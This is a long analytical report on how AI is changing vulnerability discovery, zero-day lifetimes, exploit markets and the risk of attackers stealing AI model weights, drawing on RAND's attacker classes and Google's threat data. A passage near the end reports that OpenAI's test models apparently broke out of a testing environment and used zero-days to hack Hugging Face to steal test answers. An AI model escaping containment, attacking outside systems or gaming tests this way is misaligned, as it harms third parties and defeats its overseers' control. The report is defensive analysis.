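The largest published results come from the AI company Anthropic. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because it had no adequate safeguards against misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

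Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. The model raised few false alarms but overrated the severity of many flaws. If the unchecked ones are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

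Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75. It said that most of the reports were only a few weeks old and that it had probably missed some patches. It also said that volunteer maintainers could not keep up, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that figure is too low if it leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

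In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic would not release the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The independent reviews and the partners' counts make it unlikely that most of the flaws are imaginary, but outsiders cannot judge how many of them an attacker could use.

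Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them. Most were zero-days until reported, and the full list was about twelve times as long as the notional agency's 69. Anthropic was trying to report them as fast as it could, and most probably had no working exploit. Still, a thief who copied the list could have started writing exploits without first having to find the flaws, so AI companies now have to protect their lists of flaws as well as their weights.

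Other models can find many of the same flaws, which matters more for exploit lifetimes than how many flaws any one company finds. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on general release, was comparable to Mythos. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Aisle knew there was something to find, so its success is weaker evidence that those models would have found the flaws unprompted.

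Vendors are fixing more flaws. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 in June 2026 and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Google has also found many more flaws in Chrome, though it did not answer when SecurityWeek asked how many of them AI had found. The supply of flaws seems to run out in some well-maintained code. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl, a small and much-studied program for transferring data.

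### What attackers have done with AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

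The attacker still needed a valid password, so the exploit alone was not enough to break in. The tool's programmer had written an exception that wrongly trusted certain logins. Using such an exception doesn't crash anything, so a fuzzer would be unlikely to notice it. A language model can read the code, work out what the programmer intended and notice where the code contradicts it. AI may therefore find flaws that older automated tools missed for years, as well as finding the usual ones faster.

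Google inferred the use of AI from the script's long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and apparently made-up severity score. It had high confidence that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

State hackers are also trying to find flaws with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group tell Gemini, Google's model, to act as a router security expert and look for flaws in TP-Link firmware. Other attackers experimented with a plug-in that gave a model 85,000 past cases from a Chinese bug-reporting site. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google did not report that any of these efforts had produced a working zero-day,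 but it would see only part of such work, because a careful intelligence service would run a model on its own computers.

If AI were already giving attackers many more zero-days, defenders should be detecting more of them. The best source on this so far, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), compares disclosures and attacks up to August 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month, up from 10.5 in 2025. The average for zero-days alone rose from 8 to 11.

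The analysts quoted in Greig (2026), *Google*, attribute the growth to fast attacks using known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That is broadly right, though zero-days account for 3 of the 7.5 additional flaws a month. Much of the increase in zero-days came from August, when attackers exploited 22. If the average of 11 includes that month, the other seven months averaged between 9 and 10, not much above the 2025 level.

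One month is too little to establish a trend, and there is more than one possible cause. In its yearly counts, Google Threat Intelligence Group treats a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, even if the vendor already knew of it. When vendors receive thousands of reports and take weeks to fix them, attackers have more time to find the same flaws. Google's count could therefore rise because patching had slowed, even if attackers had become no better at finding flaws.

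Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others, and Google rated 58 percent as medium risk, compared with 28 percent of the others. Only about 3 percent of either group rated above medium. Google thinks much of the difference between the groups comes from researchers pointing their AI agents at important systems. It also warns that public records miss many AI-found flaws.

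The security firm VulnCheck found little sign that AI discoveries lead to more attacks. According to CyberScoop, VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.2 percent. Glasswing and its main competitors also started only in April and May. More importantly, VulnCheck's sample includes only publicly disclosed flaws, so it is weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

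Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI software in 2026, Mascellino reports. Of these, 782 were in frameworks for running AI agents and 212 were in software that serves models to users. Serving software often runs on the machines that hold the weights, and nearly a quarter of its flaws involved interfaces that required no login or servers that an outsider could trick into sending requests. Google had seen no zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. This seems to conflict with the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's test models used zero-days, unless Google left the case out because no malicious person was behind it.

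### How far have lifetimes fallen?

Nobody has repeated Ablon and Bogart's study of private exploits since AI discovery became widespread, so any estimate of current lifetimes is indirect. Google found that disclosures doubled, which allows a crude estimate. If a secret flaw also became twice as likely to be disclosed in any given year, the mean lifetime would halve to about 3.4 years. An agency would then need to acquire 20 exploits a year to keep its stock at 69.

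Figures for Firefox suggest a larger effect. Mythos found 271 of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150, according to *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026), an article by ZeroPath, which sells AI security tools. That made the total 2.8 times what everyone else had found. If disclosure permanently became 2.8 times as likely, the mean lifetime would fall to about two and a half years. For it to fall to six months, disclosure would have to become almost fourteen times as likely.

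These calculations could be wrong in either direction. A first sweep with a new model finds a backlog, and later sweeps may find less. Greig notes that a few vendors, including the router maker Totolink, account for many of this year's disclosures, and those disclosures may have little to do with the flaws an agency would choose to keep. On the other hand, the flaws an attacker finds with AI are the most likely to be found by another AI. Six months seems too short as an average lifetime for everything an agency holds, but it may be too long for a browser flaw that a public model found last week.

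A government could measure this by running current models on the software that contains its stockpiled flaws, without telling them where to look, and counting how many of those flaws they find. Any flaw that a cheap public model finds will probably soon be useless.

### What it costs to find a flaw

Xint, another company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, tested seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript from websites. The flaw was not in the models' training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best of the earlier models ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

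For comparison, about $17,000 of Ablon and Bogart's $30,000 labour estimate is for a 30-day search for a flaw. Part of the gap is due to the test, because Xint knew that the flaw existed and could tell when a model had found it. An attacker would also pay for searches that find nothing and for checking false alarms. But even if only one search in 100 succeeded, the computing cost would be $424 per flaw. A test on one flaw chosen by a vendor cannot establish a general price, but it is convincing evidence that AI lowers the cost of finding flaws.

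An attacker must also turn a flaw into a working exploit. In July 2026, ZeroPath gave models the much harder task of finding an unknown flaw and turning it into an exploit that runs code remotely. The targets were seven of the most important programs on the internet, including Firefox, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the web server nginx. ZeroPath also included 2010 versions of six of these programs and 2015 versions of six, which it expected to be easier targets.

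The models worked in an isolated environment with the program's source code and no internet access. To succeed, an exploit had to make the target run a particular program that could read a secret. ZeroPath then repeated the attack on fresh copies, including one built on a different version of Linux, to check that it worked more generally. It also tried two deliberately vulnerable targets to make sure the system could record a success.

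GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each had 19 runs, apparently one for each of the 19 targets, and neither produced a working exploit, even against the software from 2010. Opus 5 refused the task in 10 of its runs, so those runs measured its safeguards, which a thief could remove, rather than its ability.

ZeroPath's result is good evidence that these models could not break into the internet's best-defended programs in a single attempt with the standard coding tools their makers supply. It is weaker evidence of what a well-funded team could do with the same models. Such a team could try each target hundreds of times and use a system like the one Anthropic gives its Glasswing partners, which maps the code, divides it among many copies of the model and sorts the results.

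Later events have narrowed the gap. Both companies have released newer models since the test. By October XBOW had built its Chrome exploit chain in six days with a public OpenAI model. Chrome was not among ZeroPath's targets, but it is about as hard to attack as Firefox. ZeroPath wrote that no AI had clearly found such a flaw from scratch and used it against a real target. The attack on Hugging Face that month came close, although its software was probably much less hardened than OpenSSH.

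### Half-days and the market for exploits

Before AI, exploit buyers could expect to worry about disclosure only after someone reported the flaw. D'Antoine argues that buyers of half-days, which are zero-days in products that AI models search heavily, must consider the risk of disclosure from the day they buy.

D'Antoine also expects more duplicates. A customer may buy an exploit and find that it already has several like it, or that a rival has bought the same one. A researcher who looks for flaws with a model on another company's servers may reveal the results to that company, which might make the exploit worthless to an intelligence service even if it works well. Some customers may also decide that they can produce all the exploits they need with AI and stop buying. She thinks the market could swing quickly between too many exploits and too few.

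Single, easily found flaws will probably become cheap, while reliable exploit chains against well-defended products will probably keep their price. Building such a chain takes skill that automated search does not replace, and each round of patches makes working chains scarcer. But chains also stop working sooner when vendors fix flaws faster, so a supplier who can replace a patched flaw within days may become more valuable than one who sells a finished chain. That would favour subscriptions over single sales, and large suppliers over lone researchers.

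Payment terms may change before prices do. Operation Zero held back 40 percent of the payment in its last contract with Peter Williams. That would be about right if exploits had a mean lifetime of six months, because each would then have a 39 percent chance of failing within three months. The share looks excessive only if flaws last for years.

Vendors are already changing the rewards they pay for reported flaws. Google is lowering its payments for some kinds of Chrome and Android flaw and raising them for others, according to AI Directory's *AI tools reshape bug bounties and vulnerability reporting*, a summary of reporting by *WIRED*. One researcher said he had submitted about three times as many bugs as a year earlier. The curl project ended its reward programme in January because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written reports. Public records of exploit sales are too sparse to show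 whether brokers' prices have changed in the same way.

### Will governments run out of exploits?

*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies could use AI to find and fix flaws continuously, before anyone turns them into exploits. Police and intelligence agencies that buy hacking tools to get around encryption would then have fewer flaws to work with. The agencies might respond by pressing companies to build in deliberate access, which hostile hackers could also look for.

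Schneier expects something similar but is less sure about the timing. He predicted in September on his blog, Schneier on Security (2026), that the number of flaws found would keep rising as models improved, then fall as the undiscovered flaws ran out. He said nobody knows how high the number will go or how fast it will drop. He thought AI was so far helping defenders more than attackers.

A flaw-finding tool reduces the total number of flaws only if it removes them faster than programmers add new ones, and programmers using AI write much more code. This is easiest for software like the core of a phone's operating system, which changes slowly and has a rich owner. It is much harder for a fast-growing product with a small security team, which describes a lot of AI software.

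Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a future in which new programs have no easily findable flaws, but it notes that many existing devices have no security team behind them and some cannot be patched. An agency could therefore lose most of its phone exploits and still have many that work on old routers. For an AI developer, Green's argument is more reassuring about employees' phones than about the network equipment in front of its servers.

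Even people who expect defenders to win eventually think attackers may gain first. Otto (March 2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that three prominent security experts, including Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expected a "perfect storm" in attackers' favour for two years. DeSouza (April 2026) wrote in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk". DeSouza runs Google's security products business, and companies that sell protection have a reason to stress the danger.

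The argument is still sound, because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it and someone builds an exploit, while a defender has to check the report, write a patch, test it and get it installed. Anthropic's backlog shows how long that can take. Exploited zero-days rose only modestly up to August, so the danger so far has come mostly from attackers exploiting patched flaws faster. That could change quickly if models that can build whole exploit chains become cheap and widely available.

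### Can Gold Eagle speed up the fixes?

Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, is supposed to shorten the dangerous period by checking reports and coordinating patches. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch or protect first. That would be useful, since a single monthly update from Microsoft contained 622 fixes. Gold Eagle could also spare maintainers some duplicate reports. According to AI Directory, Linux creator Linus Torvalds has complained that duplicate AI reports make the project's security mailing lists hard to manage.

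Most of the delay comes later, though. Glasswing's results show that the bottleneck is now a shortage of people who can check reports and write patches, rather than finding flaws. A clearinghouse that only collects and forwards reports would not reduce that backlog. Anthropic seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the company's support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying patches. Gold Eagle's critics are right that it needs more analysts, but funding maintainers might do more good.

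The stockpile formula also applies to the clearinghouse. If the clearinghouse received 10,000 serious flaws a year and each took 90 days to fix, it would hold about 2,500 unpatched flaws at any time, far more than any estimate of the NSA's stockpile. If fixes took two weeks, it would hold about 380. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show that faster patching is also the best protection against theft from the clearinghouse, because it leaves fewer flaws to steal.

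Gold Eagle could also supply some of the missing evidence on lifetimes by publishing how long reports wait for a patch and how many people independently report each flaw. Outsiders could then estimate how often different AI tools find the same flaw.

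## Which attackers can use zero-days against an AI developer

A lone hacker can rarely find or afford a zero-day that is useful against an AI developer. A criminal group can get a few, and a leading state can hold dozens. An attacker with many zero-days probably has one for whatever product it needs to break into. RAND's experts estimated these abilities in 2024. AI has since made flaws easier to find, so their estimates for the weaker attackers already look too low.

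### What RAND's scores measure

For RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, experts scored how likely each class of operation was to succeed with each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 percent. The table gives the scores for the four ways of running unauthorised code, then for some alternatives.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
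|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that the target has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Publicly known flaws without a complete patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
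| Bribing or recruiting employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each score is for one operation against a company with only SL1 security, and any real progress towards the weights counts as success. Running code on an employee's laptop does not count if the laptop gives the attacker no useful permissions. The experts also had to consider whether the attacker would go ahead, given the cost and risk, so a state that has a suitable exploit but would rather save it gets a lower score than its technical ability alone would justify.

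RAND is inconsistent about whose ability the scores describe. A note to the scores refers to an arbitrary attacker in each class, but the explanation of the method refers to the most capable one. The difference is largest for OC3, which includes both well-known ransomware gangs and disgruntled employees. RAND's explanation mentions this mixture, so the OC3 scores probably describe the most capable criminal groups.

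A state can also attack the same developer more than once. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, a state that tried five times would have a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, since a defence that stops one attempt may well stop the next.

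The experts disagreed widely about access to zero-days at scale and about what would stop a leading state. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts thought standard industry practice was enough to stop such a state, while others thought nothing physically possible would work. Nevo considered the optimists clearly wrong, because states have broken into companies that followed standard practice. Nevo also thought the pessimists were exaggerating, because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted. The scores for zero-days at scale are best read as a rough midpoint of differing opinions.

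### Amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2)

RAND put the market price of a zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, so an OC1 attacker, an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, cannot buy one. A few days also used to be too little time to find one. Amateurs mostly tried known exploits against many targets at once, hoping that some had not been updated.

OC2's whole budget of $10,000 might buy the cheapest exploit on the market, probably for a product that few companies use. A lone professional with several weeks might find a flaw but would have little time left to build an exploit for it. RAND's score of 2 for individual zero-days seems reasonable for 2024.

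AI has changed these limits more than RAND expected. RAND marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including tricking employees and attacking machine-learning software, but it did not mark either zero-day vector. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions of the five classes with the same staff numbers and budgets, although the same money now pays for far more searching for flaws. At $424 per flaw, an illustrative cost based on Xint's test, an OC1 budget would pay for two flaws and an OC2 budget for 23.

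Those would be flaws rather than working exploits, and many would be useless for reaching the weights. ZeroPath's failed attempts in July suggest that an amateur with a public model still could not break into OpenSSH. XBOW produced an exploit chain for Chrome in October, but it specialises in such work. RAND's score of 1 for amateurs may still be right for well-defended software, though it is probably too low for a training tool with few users.

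### Criminal groups and insiders (OC3)

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that OC3 is the lowest level at which attackers have zero-days. If two of an OC3 operation's ten professionals write exploits, and each finishes four a year, as one of Ablon and Bogart's teams did, a six-month operation produces four exploits. Four exploits are enough to get past a few barriers, but not to cover every product the developer might use.

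A criminal group that bought its exploits could probably still afford only one good one for an AI developer's network, and would have to use stolen passwords or known but unpatched flaws for the rest of the route. At the prices Crowdfense pays, exploits for a firewall, Linux and a VMware hypervisor would together cost $700,000 of the group's $1 million budget. But a broker would charge more than it paid, and most brokers say they sell only to governments.

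Most criminals do not need a zero-day. In each class from OC1 to OC3, tricking employees scores higher than using individual zero-days. A zero-day is worth the expense mainly when the target has trained its staff, issued hardware keys and installed its updates, or when one exploit works against many victims.

Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which attackers claiming to belong to CL0P, an extortion brand, used one or two zero-days in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and other operations. The attacks began by 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, and may have begun a month earlier. In late September the attackers emailed executives at numerous organisations, saying they had stolen the organisations' data. Any AI developer that used the product could have been a victim. The attackers would not have found weights in the software,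 but they might have found credentials or the names of useful employees.

RAND also puts insiders in OC3. An employee who wants to steal weights may have no hacking skills or zero-days, but starts inside the network with a valid account. RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs because both can get past the first line of defence, so many of the same protections work against both. An insider could also have reason to buy a single exploit. Someone who can log in to a server that holds weights, but cannot read the files, may need only one flaw that gives administrator rights.

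### State operations (OC4 and OC5)

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). One intelligence service can run many OC4 operations and, occasionally, an OC5 operation. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, according to an estimate cited by RAND. That would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations at the full $10 million each.

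Access to zero-days at scale depends on the country. China receives flaws through its reporting rules, while a country with few security researchers would have to break into the places where others discuss or report them. RAND's score of 4 therefore probably fits China better than it fits a medium-sized European intelligence service, even though both can run OC4 operations.

Widely used software has enough flaws for attackers to stockpile them. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported in OpenSSL over nine years. Because attackers have often found flaws years before anyone reported them, RAND expects a capable attacker to know of several unreported flaws at any time.

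Nevo described OC4 operations as the "quantity-over-quality" part of a leading state's work, in which the state wants the result but can accept being caught. In an OC5 operation, the state can choose the target first and then study everything the target runs, down to the firmware of its AI chips. If 100 of the operation's 1,000 specialists each wrote four exploits a year, they would produce 400 a year for a single target. By the estimates Ablon and Bogart collected, 100 people would be 3 to 33 percent of the world's top-tier researchers, which makes this difficult, though AI tools make it less so.

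Stuxnet used at least four zero-days against one target. *The Washington Post* reported that, at the time of the Vault 7 leak, the CIA had exploits for iPhones, Android phones, the three main desktop operating systems, several makes of router and four browsers. A leading state may also know whole methods of attack that nobody else has discovered. Researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking many encryption systems, in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by the mid-1970s, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it then.

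All of this assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND notes that a developer has a much harder problem if its own government has a history of using state power for hacking or physical operations at home. Such a government may be able to get the files without an exploit by ordering an employee to hand them over.

### Why an exploit's price misleads

A state may have paid for an exploit years ago, so the extra cost of using it against one more company is mostly the operators' time and servers. RAND therefore considers it a mistake for a developer to hear that a Chrome exploit costs $500,000 and conclude that it need only worry about attackers who would spend that much to get in.

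The state also risks losing the exploit. Suppose that replacing it would cost $500,000 and that each use has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. The expected loss is then $25,000 per use, and the exploit would last for 20 uses on average. If the developer's monitoring raised the chance of exposure to 50 percent, the expected loss would rise to $250,000 per use.

Those probabilities are illustrative, and the real loss from exposure can be greater. A replacement exploit may take six to eighteen months to develop, according to estimates DeSombre Bernsen collected. Defenders who learn about the flaw can also search their old records for signs of its use and may discover other operations in which the state exploited it.

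A careful state will therefore try a stolen password or a known flaw first and keep its best exploits for targets that justify the risk of losing them. This restraint protects a leading AI developer less than it protects most companies, because successfully stealing a model that cost $200 million to train would be worth losing many exploits.

Shorter zero-day lifetimes could also make states less careful about using their exploits. A state that expects a flaw to stay secret for seven years loses a lot if an attack exposes it now. If an AI tool will probably find the same flaw within six months, the state loses much less and has a reason to use the exploit while it still works. Faster discovery by defenders might therefore lead to more zero-day attacks for a time, even as stockpiles shrink.

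### Two zero-days or fifty

An attacker reaches a barrier, such as the firewall around the servers that hold the weights. Each zero-day in the attacker's collection has some chance of fitting, which means that it works against that product as the developer has set it up. Suppose the chance is 5 percent. An attacker with two zero-days fails if neither fits, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. The chance that at least one fits is therefore 10 percent. With 50 zero-days, the calculation is:

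**1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 percent**

If a random zero-day has a 5 percent chance of fitting a barrier at an AI company, an attacker needs 14 of them for better than even odds that at least one fits. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real chance. The table shows how much the number needed depends on this figure.

| Zero-days held | If each has a 1% chance of fitting | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 20% chance |
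|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | More than 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | More than 99% |

The calculation treats the zero-days as independent, but those in real collections are not. If the 50 flaws are in only five products, with ten in each, the collection helps only if the developer uses one of those products for this barrier. If there is a 5 percent chance that the developer uses each product, the attacker's chance falls from 92 to 23 percent. The other nine flaws in each product are still useful as spares if one is patched.

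An attacker can also do better than chance by looking for flaws in the products its target uses. A criminal group that learns which VPN gateway a developer uses and finds one flaw in it is more likely to get through that gateway than a state with 50 flaws in other products. The state's advantage returns at the next barrier, where the group has to search for another flaw, and it grows with the number of barriers.

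RAND adds that a large collection of zero-days weakens the defences developers use to detect intruders. Monitoring tools are software too, so an attacker with enough zero-days may have one that works against them. A modest number of extra barriers can stop an attacker with two zero-days but may only delay one with 50.

Attackers with few zero-days can use n-days for the other steps of an attack. In late 2025, Charrier and colleagues obtained a three-step exploit chain for a SonicWall remote-access appliance. The first step got past the login with a flaw that SonicWall had patched in January 2025. The second ran commands through a flaw that SonicWall had quietly fixed in March 2024. Only the last step, which gave full control of the device, used a zero-day. An outsider could not reach that flaw directly, so the chain would have failed against an updated appliance. An attacker with more zero-days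 could have used them in place of the two patched flaws.

### What attackers did in 2025

Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 and attributed some of them to particular kinds of attacker. Their count is the best public check on RAND's classes. Enterprise products accounted for 43 of the 90, including 21 in security and networking products. Operating systems accounted for 39, including 15 on phones, and browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the total.

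| Attacker | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 | Typical targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | At least 11 | Not given | Not given | Phones and browsers |
| Chinese espionage groups | At least 10 | 5 | 12 | Edge and networking devices |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | 5 | 10 | Often enterprise software |
| North Korean state groups | 0 | 5 | Not given | Not given |

The figure for spyware vendors is a minimum, based on Google's finding that, for the first time, they and their customers used more zero-days than all state espionage groups combined. These attackers account for at least about 30 of the 90 zero-days. Other groups, or attackers Google could not identify, used the rest.

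Criminals used about as many detected zero-days as Chinese spies did, which supports RAND's view that OC3 groups can get individual zero-days. The ability seems concentrated in a few gangs. FIN11 (the group behind most use of the CL0P brand) or attackers linked to it exploited zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. In July 2025, UNC2165, a group with ties to the Russian gang Evil Corp, used a zero-day to break in for the first time. Other attackers exploited the same flaw that month, so they and UNC2165 may have bought the exploit from the same seller. Still, nine detected zero-days is very few for all the world's criminals, and only two of them reportedly led to ransomware. RAND's score of 4 seems right for a group like FIN11 but too high for an ordinary gang.

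Spyware customers do not fit neatly into the classes, because a small intelligence service with no exploit developers can attack phones almost as well as a leading state can. According to RAND, one NSO exploit let all of NSO's clients run malware on any iPhone for years. But the tool the service rents works only on phones, not on firewalls or servers. The danger for an AI developer is that a spyware customer reads an engineer's messages or takes login codes from the engineer's phone, then uses them to reach the developer's network.

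Chinese groups are a more direct threat because they attack the equipment that guards company networks. Just over half of the zero-day use that Google attributed to state espionage groups involved edge devices and security appliances. Attackers also exploited less popular products. Google counted 20 vendors with exactly one exploited zero-day each, so a developer should not assume that attackers will ignore an unusual product.

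### Shared exploits and stolen source code

Google thinks that Chinese espionage groups increasingly share exploits. In the past, the best-resourced groups kept their zero-days to themselves. Charrier and colleagues now see otherwise separate groups exploiting the same flaw, sooner and sooner after it is disclosed. If the groups share, a small team can use exploits that it could never have developed, and the state spreads the development cost over more targets. However, an exploit is more likely to be exposed when more groups use it.

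The evidence that many Chinese groups have the same exploits is better for flaws near or after disclosure than for flaws that are still secret. Several groups could have built their own exploits by studying the same patch, and AI makes that faster. A state might also wait to share an exploit widely until it expects to lose it. A developer should probably assume that any Chinese group could have an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw within days, but cannot assume that every group has access to the whole national stockpile.

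Chinese spies may also be stealing material that would help them find new flaws. In 2025, operators whom Google links to China used malware called BRICKSTORM to break into technology companies. They took intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents. Someone with a vendor's source code can search it for flaws, or have an AI model do so, and then use those flaws to attack the vendor's customers.

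Source code theft could hurt an AI developer in two ways. If thieves steal code from the company that makes the developer's VPN gateway, the developer becomes easier to attack through no fault of its own. If they steal the developer's internal code, they can search it for a way through the interface that protects the weights. Outsiders normally find such software hard to attack because they cannot get a copy. Developers therefore have a reason to protect this code almost as carefully as the weights, even if it reveals nothing about how the model works.

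Google presents the BRICKSTORM thefts as a possible new pattern, and Charrier and colleagues do not name any zero-day that came from the stolen code. It is plausible that the thieves wanted the code to find zero-days, but they could also have wanted it for commercial reasons.

### Why detected attacks undercount

Google's count leaves out any zero-day that a state was still using undetected at the end of 2025. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices but think the true number is higher, because intruders there often go unnoticed. They also suspect that detected browser attacks have declined partly because attackers have become better at hiding them.

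Detection can take a long time even at well-defended organisations. In the SolarWinds attack, which the United States attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, hackers put a backdoor in network-management software that 18,000 organisations installed. They then targeted more than 200 of these more closely, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had undetected access for about 14 months. They got in mainly through a corrupted software update rather than a zero-day, but a zero-day would have been no easier to notice.

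The undercount is probably much worse for spies than for criminals. The people behind the Oracle thefts emailed their victims because they had to reveal the theft to extort them. A spy who has copied a file wants the owner never to know. The nine criminal zero-days may therefore be fairly close to the true number, while the ten Chinese ones could be a small fraction of the total. A single year's count can also mislead. North Korea's fell from five to zero, but the country probably did not lose the ability to use zero-days within a year.

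Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, and people who work in security may have reasons to stress the threat. But the claim is consistent with the difficulty Murray and colleagues had in modelling such attacks. They described only in general terms how OC4 and OC5 operations get into a network, because the methods are often unknown or vary too much. Google's count is good evidence of which products attackers exploit, but weak evidence of how many zero-days an OC5 operation could use.

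### Has anyone stolen weights with a zero-day?

No one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights with a zero-day. The Llama and Mistral leaks came from people who already had copies.

The closest public case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Selane (2026), in *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals*, reported that OpenAI's models chained several vulnerabilities to steal test answers. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, wrote that the models broke out of a testing environment before attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face mostly hosts models that anyone can download, so the case provides little evidence about how well a frontier developer protects secret weights.

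The attack also does not fit RAND's classes, which are based on an operation's people, time and budget. Nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack, and the models that carried it out were not a team of specialists. A developer that tests capable models has to consider that they might use zero-days inside its own network, where they may start much closer to the weights than any outside attacker.

The absence of a public theft is weak evidence that none has happened. If one theft in ten becomes public, which is a guess, the chance that all of them would have stayed secret is 73 percent for three thefts and 12 percent for 20. On that assumption, the public record is evidence against frequent thefts but hardly rules out a few. The two leaks that did become known were hard to miss because someone posted the files online. A state that stole weights to run on its own computers would have strong reason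 to keep the theft secret.

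## What patching can and cannot do

How much an AI developer gains by installing updates quickly depends on how long flaws stay secret and how soon attackers can exploit them after a patch comes out. AI is probably shortening both periods.

### Three periods of exposure

A machine becomes exposed when an attacker first finds a flaw in its software. It can then stay exposed through three periods:

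- the secret period, when the vendor does not know about the flaw
- the unfixed period, when the vendor or the public knows about it but no patch exists
- the installation period, when a patch exists but the machine's owner has not installed it

Faster updating shortens only the installation period. Suppose a developer cuts this period from 30 days to 1, and the vendor releases a patch on the day it learns of the flaw. The table starts with a secret period of 6.9 years, the mean that Ablon and Bogart estimated for one group's exploits.

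| Secret period | Total exposure if installation takes 30 days | If it takes 1 day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 2,550 days | 2,521 days | 1% |
| 2.5 years | 943 days | 914 days | 3% |
| 6 months | 213 days | 184 days | 14% |
| 90 days | 120 days | 91 days | 24% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 31 days | 48% |

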